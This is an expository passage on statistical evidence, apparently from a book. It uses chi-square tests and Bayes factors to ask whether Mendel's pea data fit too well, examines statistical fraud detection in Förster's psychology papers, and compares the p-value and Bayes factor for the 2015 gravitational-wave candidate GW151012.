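Mrs Stewart's score was suspicious because it was so far from what chance predicts, but results can also be suspicious because they are too close to a prediction. The best-known example is Gregor Mendel's work, which founded genetics. Between 1856 and 1863 Mendel, a monk, grew about 29,000 pea plants and found that traits pass to later generations in fixed ratios. When he crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled ones, all the offspring were round, but in the next generation only about three seeds in four were. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, where an exact 3:1 ratio would give 5,493 and 1,831.

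Few people read Mendel's 1866 paper until three botanists rediscovered his work in 1900. A year later the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon noticed that almost all of Mendel's results were very close to the ratios his theory predicted. Radick (2022), in *Mendel the fraud?*, quotes what Weldon wrote about Mendel in a letter to a colleague: "He is either a black liar, or a wonderful man." In print, Weldon put the odds against such good agreement at 16 to 1 for the single-trait crosses and 20 to 1 for the cross with three traits. Fisher repeated the 16 to 1 figure in a talk as an undergraduate in 1911, and in 1936 published a much more thorough analysis.

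### The left tail of chi-square

Fisher used the *chi-square statistic*, written χ². For each category, we take the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, square it and divide by E. We then add up the results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Piegorsch (1990), in *Fisher's Contributions to Genetics and Heredity*, works through Mendel's cross of two seed traits, for which the theory predicts a 9:3:3:1 ratio.

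| Seeds | Observed | Expected | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, yellow | 315 | 312.75 | 0.02 |
| Wrinkled, yellow | 101 | 104.25 | 0.10 |
| Round, green | 108 | 104.25 | 0.13 |
| Wrinkled, green | 32 | 34.75 | 0.22 |
| Total | 556 | 556 | 0.47 |

Once we know the total and three of the counts, we can work out the fourth, so this experiment has three *degrees of freedom*. If the theory is right and the seeds are a random sample, χ² averages 3, the number of degrees of freedom. A large χ² means the theory fits badly, so larger values count as more extreme. The p-value for χ² = 0.47 is 0.925, which would satisfy a researcher testing Mendel's theory.

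A fit this good or better happens by chance about one time in 13, so one such experiment is unremarkable. But we can add up the χ² values of independent experiments, and their degrees of freedom, to check whether the fit stays this good. A total far below the degrees of freedom means that the counts scatter less than random samples should. We test for this with the left tail of the chi-square distribution, which contains the small values. *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables* (Cahusac, 2024) argues that researchers should use χ² only for this purpose, because it measures variance, and should test proportions with likelihood ratios.

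Fisher pooled nearly everything in Mendel's paper. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, reproduce his results:

| Experiments | Degrees of freedom | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 0.74 |
| Two traits | 8 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| Ratios in egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.9987 |
| Three traits | 26 | 15.32 | 0.95 |
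| Individual plants shown as examples | 20 | 12.49 | 0.90 |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 | 0.99993 |

The chi-squared total for Mendel's experiments is about half its expected value. Fisher calculated that 7 in 100,000 repetitions of all the experiments would fit the theory so closely. Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000.

Fisher had a separate argument about the 2:1 ratios. To test whether a plant with a dominant trait was pure or a hybrid, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and called it a hybrid if any of them showed the recessive trait. A hybrid has a probability of (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%, of producing ten offspring without the recessive trait, so Mendel should have mistaken some hybrids for pure plants. Among 600 plants, the expected number counted as pure was therefore about 222.5, not 200, but Mendel reported 201.

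This gives us two point hypotheses, and the data favour the ratio Mendel expected over the one his method should have produced by a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 1. Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, object that Mendel can't have grown exactly ten offspring from every plant. About 2% of his seeds failed, so the chance that all 1,000 seeds in one such experiment came up is about one in a billion. If he sowed spare seeds and examined more than ten plants per family, he would have misclassified fewer plants and 201 is less surprising, but if he sowed only ten seeds per family, some families had nine plants or fewer and 201 is more surprising.

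### A Bayes factor for the close fit

As in the two-widths example, a p-value this close to 1 becomes evidence against H0 only when we consider a narrower alternative. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Fisher or his critics. Both hypotheses accept Mendel's theory of inheritance. H0 says that his counts show ordinary sampling variation, and H1 says that the squared deviations are on average only v times as large. If v is 0.5, the counts scatter as if Mendel had used samples twice as big as he reported. Dividing the density of χ² = 41.6 under H1 by its density under H0 gives

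B10 = v^(−42) × exp[−(41.6/2)(1/v − 1)].

With v = 0.5 this is 2⁴² × e^(−20.8), or about 4,000. It is the product of the factors for the groups in Fisher's table, which are 29 for the egg and pollen cells, about 4 each for the 3:1 ratios, the two-trait cross and the three-trait cross, 2 for the example plants and 1.2 for the 2:1 ratios. Only the factor of 29 would count as strong evidence on either verbal scale.

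The factor depends on v:

| v | B10 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 430 |
| 0.6 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 4,100 |
| 0.4 | 1,500 |
| 0.3 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 6 million |

We chose v = 0.5 after seeing the data, and it is almost exactly the best-fitting value, 41.6/84 = 0.495. A. W. F. Edwards derived a formula for the factor at the best-fitting value, which also gives about 4,100. Cahusac recommends this formula for checking the integrity of data. Averaging the factor with equal weight on every v from 0 to 1 gives about 800, which is a fairer measure of the evidence.

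The factor also depends on how we count the results. Edwards split the data into 84 yes-or-no counts, used Fisher's corrected ratio in some experiments, and avoided counting some seeds twice. Ellis and colleagues report that his total was 48.91 instead of 41.6. This lowers the factor at v = 0.5 to about 105 and the average over v to about 40. An average of 40 is still strong evidence of too little scatter, but it would no longer overcome prior odds of 1 to 100.

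### What could have reduced the scatter

Fisher concluded that most of the data "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations". Radick quotes a private letter in which Fisher called this an "abominable discovery". Fisher did not blame Mendel, but suggested that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected had deceived him.

Many innocent processes would have the same effect. Mendel might have repeated experiments that seemed to have gone wrong, or stopped counting when the ratio looked right. He might have thrown out plants he suspected of contamination by stray pollen. He might also have unconsciously put doubtful peas in whichever category brought the ratio closer to what he expected, as Fisher had suggested in 1911. The counts might even vary less than those from coin tosses because of the way pea plants form pollen.

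The biological explanation is the easiest to check. Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, describe how the pea geneticist Norman Weeden collected other scientists' counts going back to 1927 and found that they scatter as much as expected. Weeden favoured biased classification, falsification by an assistant, or both. He reported that the fit is most suspicious for the traits he considers hardest to classify. Sussmilch and colleagues disagree with him about how hard classification is. They crossed a yellow-seeded line with a green-seeded one, and the second generation fell clearly into two groups once they had peeled back part of the seed coat. They still accept that Mendel may have met some ambiguous peas.

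The Bayes factor for reduced scatter doesn't help us choose between these explanations because they all predict reduced scatter. Suppose we start with a 79% probability that Mendel reported ordinary random samples, 20% that he selected or classified results with some innocent bias, and 1% that somebody invented data. If the Bayes factor against ordinary sampling is 800 for both innocent bias and invention, their probabilities become about 95% and 5%, and ordinary sampling drops to 0.5%. Innocent bias is still 20 times as probable as invention, much as the odds between deception and telepathy hardly moved in Jaynes's example. To separate the two, we need evidence that is more probable under one than under the other.

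### Adjusted or selected?

Edwards looked for such evidence in the shape of the distribution. He took the square root of the χ² for each of his 84 counts and gave it the sign of the deviation. Under H0 these values should roughly follow the standard normal curve. If Mendel had left out his worst results, the tails of the curve would be missing but the middle would keep its shape. Edwards thought the plot looked more as if somebody had adjusted the results, and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld reached the same conclusion from the p-values.

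Pires and Branco disagree, and propose a simple model. Whenever an experiment's p-value is below a cut-off α, Mendel repeats the experiment and reports the result with the larger p-value. Mendel had no p-values, so α stands for his feeling that a result looked wrong. If x is smaller than α, the reported p-value is below x only when both attempts give p-values below x, which has probability x². If x is above α, the probability that the reported p-value is below x is (1 + α)x − α. If α is 0.2, only 4% of reported p-values are below 0.2, instead of the usual 20%.

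Under H0, about 17 of the 84 p-values should be below 0.2, but Pires and Branco's table has only 5, and the lowest is 0.114. Their model predicts 3 or 4. They estimate α at 0.201, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.094 to 0.362, so under the model Mendel repeated about one experiment in five. A standard test of fit on the 84 p-values gives a p-value of 0.88 for their model and 0.0036 for H0. When they simulated Mendel's programme with this repetition rule, 66% of the runs had a larger total χ² than his, so his total was no longer surprising. The simulated values also followed the shape of Edwards's plot much better than ordinary samples did.

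They also tried a model in which Mendel repeats experiments at random, whatever their first results, and reports the better result of each pair. Even with 45% of experiments repeated, 97% of the simulated totals were larger than Mendel's actual total.

The model explains why v = 0.5 fits so well. Repeating about one experiment in five (α = 0.201) reduces the average squared deviation to 0.516 of its ordinary value, without any invented data.

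This shows that selection could have produced the numbers, but a p-value of 0.88 is not evidence that it did, especially since Pires and Branco chose α to fit the data. We can compare their model with the halved-scatter hypothesis by calculating the likelihoods of the same 84 results. Relative to H0, the Bayes factor is about 5,000 for selective repetition at α = 0.201 and about 4,600 for halved scatter. The factor for selective repetition ranges from about 1,000 to 35,000 across the confidence interval for α, so the small difference between the two factors is not meaningful.

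There are also historical objections to taking the model literally. Twenty-six of the 84 results come from one experiment on 639 plants, and Mendel couldn't have repeated the count of flower colours in one class of those plants without redoing the entire experiment. In the one repetition he described in detail, he expected a ratio of about 67:33, got 60:40 the first time and 65:35 the second, and reported both. But Pires and Branco point out that he mentions several other experiments without giving their numbers. They offer the model as an approximation of such omissions, which is more plausible than Mendel following a strict rule. They also warn that repeating experiments this way can make a wrong theory look right, particularly with small samples or more than one repetition.

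### Reassessments since 2000

Fairbanks and Rytting (2001), in *Mendelian controversies*, concluded from botanical and historical evidence that Mendel did not fabricate his data. They thought it most likely that he presented the experiments that best illustrated his theory. In 2008 Fairbanks, Edwards, Seidenfeld, Allan Franklin and Daniel Hartl published the book *Ending the Mendel-Fisher Controversy*. They rejected Fisher's other criticisms of Mendel but admitted that the data still fit too well.

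Ellis and colleagues went further in 2019 and argued that nothing about the data is statistically remarkable. Edwards had left out four plants with extreme ratios that Mendel described, such as one with 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled ones, and another with 14 round and 15 wrinkled. Adding them raises the total χ² to between 86 and 91 on 88 degrees of freedom, which is about what we would expect by chance.

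This is not a good test, because the four plants alone contribute about 41, roughly as much as Fisher's total. Mendel picked them as the extremes among about 500 plants, and their ratios are about as extreme as we should expect from that many. They are evidence that individual plants varied normally, but they can't make up for missing scatter elsewhere. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the four are not a random selection, and reply that the ten example plants from each experiment in Fisher's table aren't either. But Mendel took the first ten in each series and didn't choose them for their ratios.

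Ellis and colleagues also suggest that Mendel may have used the same plants to study height and pod shape, which gave very similar ratios of 72:28 and 71:29. If he did, those results would not be independent, but they are only two of the 84 results. Their best argument is that Mendel openly said he had left out some small experiments, and that such experiments could deviate "not insignificantly" from the expected ratio. If so, H0 is false for an innocent reason, which is close to what Pires and Branco think.

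Weeden (2025), in *Mendel elucidated*, reports that a genetic study found that one of Mendel's seven factors doesn't produce a 3:1 ratio. Mendel reported ratios close to 3:1 for all seven. If his plants carried the same gene variants as those in the study, his data may closely fit a prediction that was wrong for his peas, which would strengthen Fisher's side. Nobody in this dispute doubts that Mendel's laws are broadly right.

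### Results on a straight line

Scientists have used similar reasoning to investigate living researchers. In 2012 an anonymous whistleblower complained about papers by the social psychologist Jens Förster. One paper, by Förster and Markus Denzler, contained 12 studies, each with three groups. In every study the middle group's average score lay almost exactly halfway between the other two averages. In one study the averages were 2.87, 3.83 and 4.79, each 0.96 apart. Förster's theory predicted the order of the groups but not their spacing.

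Klaassen (2014), in *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies*, assumed that the true averages do lie on a straight line. This is generous to the accused, because any true curvature would push the observed averages further from the line. Even so, honest groups of 15 or 20 people should scatter around it. Klaassen's alternative is that fabrication has linked the errors in the three groups, making the scatter smaller. The "evidential value", V, is the likelihood of the result under whichever amount of linkage fits it best, divided by its likelihood under independence. If d is the distance from the line in standard errors, V is roughly

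V = exp[(d² − 1)/2] / |d| when d is between −1 and 1, and V = 1 otherwise.

All 12 studies had a V above 2, compared with 3 of 21 similar studies by other psychologists. Klaassen proposes multiplying the V values of all the studies in a paper, then multiplying the result by the prior odds of fabrication. For this paper, the product of the V values is at least 87 million.

V is not a Bayes factor, although it looks like one. Klaassen's alternative includes links so weak that they hardly differ from independence, so the best-fitting one always fits at least as well as H0, and V can never fall below 1. Klaassen admits that there can therefore be no exculpatory evidence, and defends this by arguing that very good science can't compensate for bad science. That may be a reasonable rule for judging a paper, but not for measuring evidence. Turing showed that a Bayes factor for fabrication averages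 at most 1 when the data are genuine, whereas the average of V for such data, using the rough formula above, is infinite.

Matuschek (2015), in *Fraud detection with statistics*, points out that the product grows exponentially with the number of studies even if every study is honest, because about one honest study in four will at least double it. By the same formula, a typical honest study multiplies the product by about 1.7, so a typical honest paper with 12 studies reaches nearly 500. A committee that began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of honesty would then usually conclude that fabrication was more probable. For 84 honest results, the number Mendel had, the product would typically exceed 10¹⁸.

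The problem comes from choosing a new best-fitting alternative for each study. Matuschek instead assumes the same reduction in scatter for every study in a paper, which leads back to Fisher's method of adding the squared deviations and looking at the left tail of chi-square. For the paper by Förster and Denzler, the total should be about 12 but is about 0.3. Matuschek's p-value for a fit this close is about 7 in a billion. If we average over v from 0 to 1, as we did for Mendel, the Bayes factor is about 330,000. This is far below 87 million, but it would still outweigh most people's prior odds.

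The correction matters more for another of Förster's papers, which had nine experiments. Investigators for the University of Amsterdam used Klaassen's method and classed the evidence against the paper as strong, mainly because two of its results were very close to a straight line. Matuschek's test gives a p-value of 0.25 for the paper as a whole, which is not convincing evidence of too little scatter.

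Matuschek adds that finding linked errors doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the data. The Amsterdam investigators wrote only of "low data veracity", whereas Klaassen treats the same statistic as evidence of fabrication. The journal later retracted Förster and Denzler's paper.

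## The gravitational-wave candidate of 12 October 2015

On 12 October 2015 two detectors in the United States picked up what looked like gravitational waves, ripples in space, from a pair of merging black holes. This event prompted D'Agostini's paper. Physicists had derived the alternative hypothesis from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, before the data came in, whereas Mendel's critics thought of their narrow alternative only after they had seen his pea counts. Physicists published a p-value of 0.045 for the event, which makes it look like a possible fluke, and a Bayes factor of about 10¹⁰ in favour of a merger.

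### Three events in one observing run

The two detectors, at Hanford in Washington and Livingston in Louisiana, make up the LIGO observatory. Each has two arms four kilometres long and uses lasers to measure tiny changes in the difference between their lengths. Two black holes in orbit lose energy and spiral inwards, so the wave they send out becomes faster and stronger until they merge, then dies away. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the First Advanced LIGO Observing Run*, searched the data from September 2015 to January 2016 for this pattern and found three events that stood out:

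| | GW150914 | GW151226 | LVT151012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses of the black holes, in Suns | 36 and 29 | 14 and 7.5 | 23 and 13 |
| Distance, in billions of light years | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 23.7 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| p-value | below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.045 |
| Significance | over 5.3 sigma | over 5.3 sigma | 1.7 sigma |
| Bayes factor, merger plus noise against noise | 3 × 10¹²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
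| Published probability that it was real | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 87% |

The digits in each name are the date. "GW" stands for gravitational wave, and "LVT" for LIGO-Virgo Trigger, a more cautious label that includes the name of a partner detector in Italy. D'Agostini calls GW150914 the Monster, and calls LVT151012 Cinderella because it lacked the five-sigma significance of its sister events.

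### How the search gave a p-value of 0.045

The published p-value came from a program called PyCBC, which worked in four steps:

1. It compared each detector's data with a large bank of predicted waveforms, or templates, and recorded a trigger wherever the signal-to-noise ratio (how strongly a template stands out from the noise) rose above 5.5.
2. It lowered a trigger's score if the power was not spread over the frequencies as the template predicts.
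3. It kept pairs of triggers from the same template that reached the two detectors within 15 milliseconds of each other. The square root of the sum of their squared scores was the ranking statistic.
4. It counted how often noise alone would produce a pair with at least as high a ranking.

The last step is difficult because nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves and record pure noise. Physicists therefore use *time slides*, in which they shift the data from one detector by a multiple of 0.1 seconds and run the search again. A real wave crosses from one site to the other in at most 10 milliseconds, so any pair that turns up in the shifted data must be due to chance. About 40 million shifts turned the search's 46.1 days of data into five million years of artificial background.

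LVT151012 had a ranking of 9.7. Accidental pairs with a ranking at least that high occur about once every 2.7 years, so we expect 0.047 of them in 46.1 days. The chance of getting at least one is about 0.045, which is the p-value.

None of the accidental pairs in five million years ranked as high as GW150914 or GW151226. The program divided its templates into three groups and counted them as three searches, so the false-alarm rate for these two events is below three in five million years. Both events have the same limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, although their Bayes factors differ by a factor of 10⁹⁹, because the limit depends on how much background the physicists generated and not on how strong the signals were.

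A second program, GstLAL, ranked the pairs by an estimated likelihood ratio between signal and noise and gave LVT151012 a p-value of 0.025, or 2.0 sigma. Unlike in the two-widths example, the low significance was therefore not due to a test statistic that ignored the alternative.

### How the Bayes factor came to ten billion

Abbott and colleagues calculated the Bayes factor from 22 seconds of data around the event. Under H0, the data contained only Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, whose level they had estimated at each frequency. Under H1, the data contained the same noise plus the wave from one merger, as seen by both detectors. A merger has about 15 parameters, including the two masses, the spins, the distance and the position in the sky, so H1 is composite and they had to calculate its marginal likelihood. For example, they gave equal prior weight to all masses from 5 to 80 Suns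 and to equal volumes of space. Two models of the waveform gave Bayes factors with natural logarithms of 22.8 and 23.0, or about 8 billion and 10 billion.

In Gaussian noise, the best-fitting merger makes the data about e^(9.7²/2), or 10²⁰, times as probable as noise alone does, by the same formula as for a shifted normal curve. Averaging over all the mergers that H1 allows lowers this by a factor of 10¹⁰, leaving a Bayes factor of 10¹⁰.

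### Why the two numbers differ

The p-value already includes the look-elsewhere effect, because an accidental pair anywhere in the 46 days would have counted against the event. The Bayes factor covers only the stretch of data that the search had picked out. The 46 days contain about 20 million periods of 0.2 seconds, so the prior odds must reflect how rarely a signal from a merger reaches us in any one of them.

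The two calculations also used different descriptions of noise. Time slides use the detectors' actual recordings, which include short bursts of disturbance called *glitches*, many of them unexplained. For the Bayes factor, H0 was ideal noise without glitches. If H0 were true, a Bayes factor of at least 10¹⁰ would have a probability of at most 1 in 10¹⁰ in a given period, by the 1/k bound, and at most 1 in 500 across all 20 million periods. The chance of an equally impressive accident, estimated from the time slides, was about 1 in 22. The comparison is rough because the two programs didn't rank events by the Bayes factor, but it suggests that the real noise produced such accidents more often than H0 would.

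The published 87% is the posterior probability that LVT151012 was a signal. Abbott and colleagues treated the triggers as a mixture of signals and noise. They took the distribution of noise rankings from the background and that of signal rankings from simulated mergers spread evenly through space, then estimated how many triggers of each kind the run contained. At the ranking of LVT151012, signals were about seven times as common as noise events. The posterior probability of noise was therefore 13%, compared with a p-value of 4.5%.

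D'Agostini cannot understand the 87% because such a probability has to depend on how probable mergers were beforehand. It does depend on that, through the estimated number of signals in the run. The two certain detections had shown that mergers are fairly common, so an event that noise would produce only once in 22 runs was more likely to be another merger than noise.

### The argument for promotion

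D'Agostini thinks that a Bayes factor of 10¹⁰ should persuade any hesitant physicist. Someone who gave a merger prior odds of only 1 to a million would now give it odds of 10,000 to 1, a probability of 99.99%. D'Agostini applies his usual test to the 87% merger probability by asking whether the experts really believe there is a 13% chance that the event was not a merger. He says they were much more confident than that.

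He also gives physical reasons for confidence. The wave went through about 20 oscillations in the range where the detectors are sensitive, with the crests getting closer together and higher, as expected. Nearly identical signals appeared almost simultaneously at two sites 3,000 kilometres apart. He says the other two events also count, because knowing that black holes of roughly these masses merge makes another such merger easier to believe. This raises the prior odds. It should also raise the Bayes factor, because we can give less weight to kinds of mergers that don't occur.

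He ends by hoping that the event would become GW151012 and that the Bayes factor would become the main figure for ranking candidates.

### What became of the event

His first hope came true in 2018, when the LIGO and Virgo collaborations published their first catalogue and listed the event as GW151012. Their improved version of PyCBC gave it a 96% probability of being real. *1-OGC* (Nitz, Capano and colleagues, 2018), an independent catalogue made from the public data, called it a confident detection, with a probability of 97.6%.

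Nitz and colleagues improved the search by checking whether a real wave would be likely to produce the differences in arrival time, strength and phase between the two detectors. They also allowed the amount of noise to vary from template to template. The false-alarm rate for the event fell to one in 24 years, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0055, or 2.5 sigma, over their 48 days of data. When they counted only the templates that resemble the black-hole mergers seen so far, the rate fell to one in 446 years, which would give 3.4 sigma, but they warn that this rate doesn't describe the search as a whole. The recording was the same in every analysis, so the rates fell only because the ranking and the range of templates changed.

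Nitz and colleagues count false alarms and real signals in the same region, so a smaller region reduces both. This avoids most of the bias that could come from choosing a region to fit the known mergers. At the rate of two certain detections in 48 days, there would be about 15 signals a year, but to be cautious the researchers used 2.7, the lower end of the plausible range. With 15, the probability that this event was a real signal would have been 99.6%.

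They also calculate that 99.92% of candidates ranked at least as high as this one are real. This is higher than the 97.6% for this event alone because it includes the many far louder signals.

### Noise that is not ideal

Ashton and Thrane (2020), in *The astrophysical odds of GW151216*, recalculated the Bayes factor with a more realistic H0. They built on Ashton, Thrane and Smith (2019), *Gravitational wave detection without boot straps*, which explains why they wanted to replace time slides. As detectors improve, real signals contaminate the background. GW150914 had already done this when its strong trigger in one detector paired up with noise in the other, and physicists had to remove it before judging the other events. Adding more time shifts also stops helping eventually, because they only recombine the same limited set of glitches. Finally, p-values are not suitable for ranking events.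 GW150914's p-value is about 100,000 times smaller than GW151012's, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more probable it is that GW150914 was real.

The table follows three events through the calculation. All the entries except the last row are natural logarithms.

| | GW150914 | GW151012 | GW151216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor, merger against ideal noise | 307 | 28.2 | 12.7 |
| The same, with an uncertain noise level | 205 | 13.2 | 3.70 |
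| Bayes factor, merger against unrelated glitches in both detectors | 12.5 | 9.63 | 3.10 |
| Posterior odds, with prior odds and possible glitches | 14.3 | 5.64 | −3.53 |
| The same, with the typical features of glitches | 16.2 | 5.74 | −3.50 |
| Probability of a merger | 0.9999999 | 0.997 | 0.03 |

Ashton and Thrane's first factor for GW151012 is e^28.2, or about 2 × 10¹². This is some 200 times the 2016 value, because they used their own noise estimate, waveform model and weights for the parameters. The calculation treats the noise level as known exactly, but they estimated it from 31 four-second stretches of data recorded just before the event. As in "Student's" problem, uncertainty about the width of the curve gives it heavier tails. For example, if we estimate a standard deviation from 31 readings around a known centre, a new reading six estimated standard deviations out is about 290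 times as probable as the normal curve implies.

Loud disturbances are therefore more probable under H0, and the Bayes factor for GW151012 falls to e^13.2, or about 540,000. Ashton and Thrane tested both versions on data they had shifted by one second, so that no real merger could match between the detectors. Some of the shifted events looked like probable mergers without the correction, but none did with it. Ashton and Thrane had wanted to avoid such time slides, but they needed them to discover that their first H0 was wrong.

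Nobody has a good theory of what glitches look like, so Ashton and colleagues assume the worst case, that a glitch looks exactly like the wave from a merger, except that glitches in the two detectors are independent. If the event is a merger, one set of masses, spins and distances has to account for both recordings, and the two arrival times must agree to within 10 milliseconds. If it is a pair of glitches, each recording can have its own set. The merger hypothesis is therefore narrower, so matching recordings favour it. For GW151012 this *coherence test* favours a merger over a pair of glitches by e^9.63, or about 15,000 to 1. That result doesn't come from assuming that glitches are rare.

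Glitches are fairly common, though. Using a day of data around each event, Ashton and Thrane estimate that each detector has a 1% to 3% probability of a glitch in any 0.2-second interval.

The prior odds come from the estimated rate of black-hole mergers in the whole Universe, about one every four or five minutes. The chance that a wave from a merger arrives in a given 0.2-second interval is then about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying this by the Bayes factor of 540,000 gives odds of 400 to 1 on a merger against noise without glitches. Allowing for glitches lowers the odds to about 280 to 1.

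The last step uses the features of the loudest glitches near the event. Fitting merger waveforms to these glitches tended to give very large masses and spins pointing opposite to the orbital rotation. GW151012 doesn't have these features, so its odds rise slightly to about 310 to 1, a probability of 0.997.

The odds that GW150914 was a merger depend heavily on the alternative hypothesis. Against ideal noise, the Bayes factor is e^307, or about 10¹³³, nearly as large as the one for Mrs Stewart's telepathy against chance. The remaining alternative is a pair of glitches that happened to match. The coherence test gives a Bayes factor of about 270,000 for a merger over such a pair. A merger is also about six times as probable beforehand as two simultaneous glitches, so the posterior odds are about 1.6 million to 1. Taking the features of nearby glitches into account raises them to 11 million to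 1. Nobody doubts the detection, but the odds depend on ruling out glitches, so an even louder signal would improve them only if it also matched better between the detectors.

### A candidate that did not survive

GW151216 is a weaker candidate from the same run. A group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton found it in the public data in 2019 and gave it a 71% probability of being real. Its black holes appeared to spin unusually fast, and other astronomers published papers on what this implied. A later search with PyCBC put the probability at only 18%.

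Ashton and Thrane started with a Bayes factor of e^12.7, or about 330,000, which would be decisive on any verbal scale. Allowing for uncertainty in the noise level reduced it to 40. With prior odds of 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, this gives posterior odds of 0.03 for a merger, and allowing for glitches barely changes them. The data still favour a merger, since they make one 40 times as likely as in an average 0.2-second period, but almost all such periods contain none.

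The prior odds would have to be about 36 times higher to make the posterior odds even. That would require mergers to be around 30 times as frequent as the best estimate, far outside its range of uncertainty. The prior odds are therefore known well enough to settle the question, though the Bayes factor is less certain. Ashton and Thrane say that the event may be worth reanalysing once there are better ways of estimating the noise.

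### Two priors for the same fifth of a second

Pratten and Vecchio (2020), in *Assessing gravitational-wave binary black hole candidates with Bayesian odds*, did a similar calculation for the same events, using the same 0.2-second period and merger rate. But their prior probability of a merger was 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 1,000 times lower.

The two priors are for different hypotheses. Ashton and Thrane count every merger in the Universe, most of which are too faint to detect. Pratten and Vecchio count only mergers close and heavy enough to produce a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 7 in a single detector, whose signals arrive about once every three or four days.

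In principle, it doesn't matter whether H1 is "a loud merger" or "any merger". Suppose that one merger in 1,000 is loud enough to detect, that the data are 10⁸ times as probable under a loud merger as under noise, and that a faint merger would produce practically the same data as noise. If H1 is "a loud merger", the Bayes factor is 10⁸. If H1 is "any merger", only a thousandth of its prior probability is on loud mergers, so the Bayes factor falls to about 10⁵. But the prior odds are 1,000 times higher, so the posterior odds are the same. This is the same trade-off as with the family of narrow curves. The Bayes factor and the prior odds should therefore come from the same paper, since another paper may define H1 differently.

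The final results do agree fairly well:

| GW151012 | Ashton and Thrane | Pratten and Vecchio |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bayes factor, merger against noise | 540,000 | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| Posterior odds, allowing for glitches | 310 | 105 |
| Probability of a merger | 0.997 | 0.99 |

Some of this agreement is probably luck. The Bayes factors differ partly because the two teams treated the noise differently, and neither team seems to have matched its distance weights exactly to the mergers included in its prior. Pratten and Vecchio spread their weights over distances up to 16 billion light years, where most mergers would be far too faint. This lowers their Bayes factor for a merger by penalising H1 for faint mergers that their prior already excludes. Ashton and Thrane gave equal weight to equal ranges of distance, which raises their Bayes factor by favouring nearby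 mergers more than a count of all mergers would. The conclusion is still robust. Pratten and Vecchio find that GW151012 would probably be a merger even if the prior were 100 times lower. They put the probability that GW151216 is a merger below 1%.

### How D'Agostini's argument holds up

D'Agostini was right about the event. Every later estimate of the probability that it was a merger is higher than the 87% he objected to, and the significance of 1.7 sigma was a poor guide to what physicists should believe. He was also right that the p-value and the Bayes factor can differ enormously for the same event. Even after the correction for the noise level, the Bayes factor is 57 decibans.

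But much of the gap between 0.045 and 10¹⁰ didn't arise in the same way as in D'Agostini's example with two curves, since both search programs already ranked events by how closely they resembled a merger. The p-value was modest because it covered 46 days of searching in detectors with real glitches, while the Bayes factor was huge because it covered one stretch of data and assumed ideal noise. If H0 is "only Gaussian noise", a glitch counts as evidence for a merger, much as cheating in a telepathy test counts as evidence for telepathy if the only alternative is chance. D'Agostini did say that he relied on the collaboration for the Bayes factor's value, and that another explanation of the signals would need its own Bayes factor.

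His claim that even a sceptic should be convinced also depended on the ideal noise. A sceptic who starts with prior odds of one to a million and uses the factor of 540,000 ends up at odds of about 0.54, a probability of 35%. That prior is close to Pratten and Vecchio's figure for loud mergers, and with their factor of 1.8 × 10⁸ it gives odds of 180 to 1. The sceptic should therefore have been convinced, but with a probability of about 99.4%, not 99.99%, and only if the prior and the factor refer to the same kind of merger.

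Ranking candidates by the Bayes factor fares worst of the recommendations. Pratten and Vecchio calculated the plain factor against Gaussian noise for dozens of triggers. GW170724, from July 2017, has a factor of about 3 × 10¹³, far higher than that of GW151012. But its two recordings don't match, and the coherence test favours a pair of unrelated glitches by about 3,000 to 1. Its posterior odds of being a merger are about one to six million. Another trigger, GW151222, has a factor of 2 × 10⁹ and posterior odds of about one to 50,000. Ranking by posterior odds, with glitches among the alternatives, puts GW151012 far above both.
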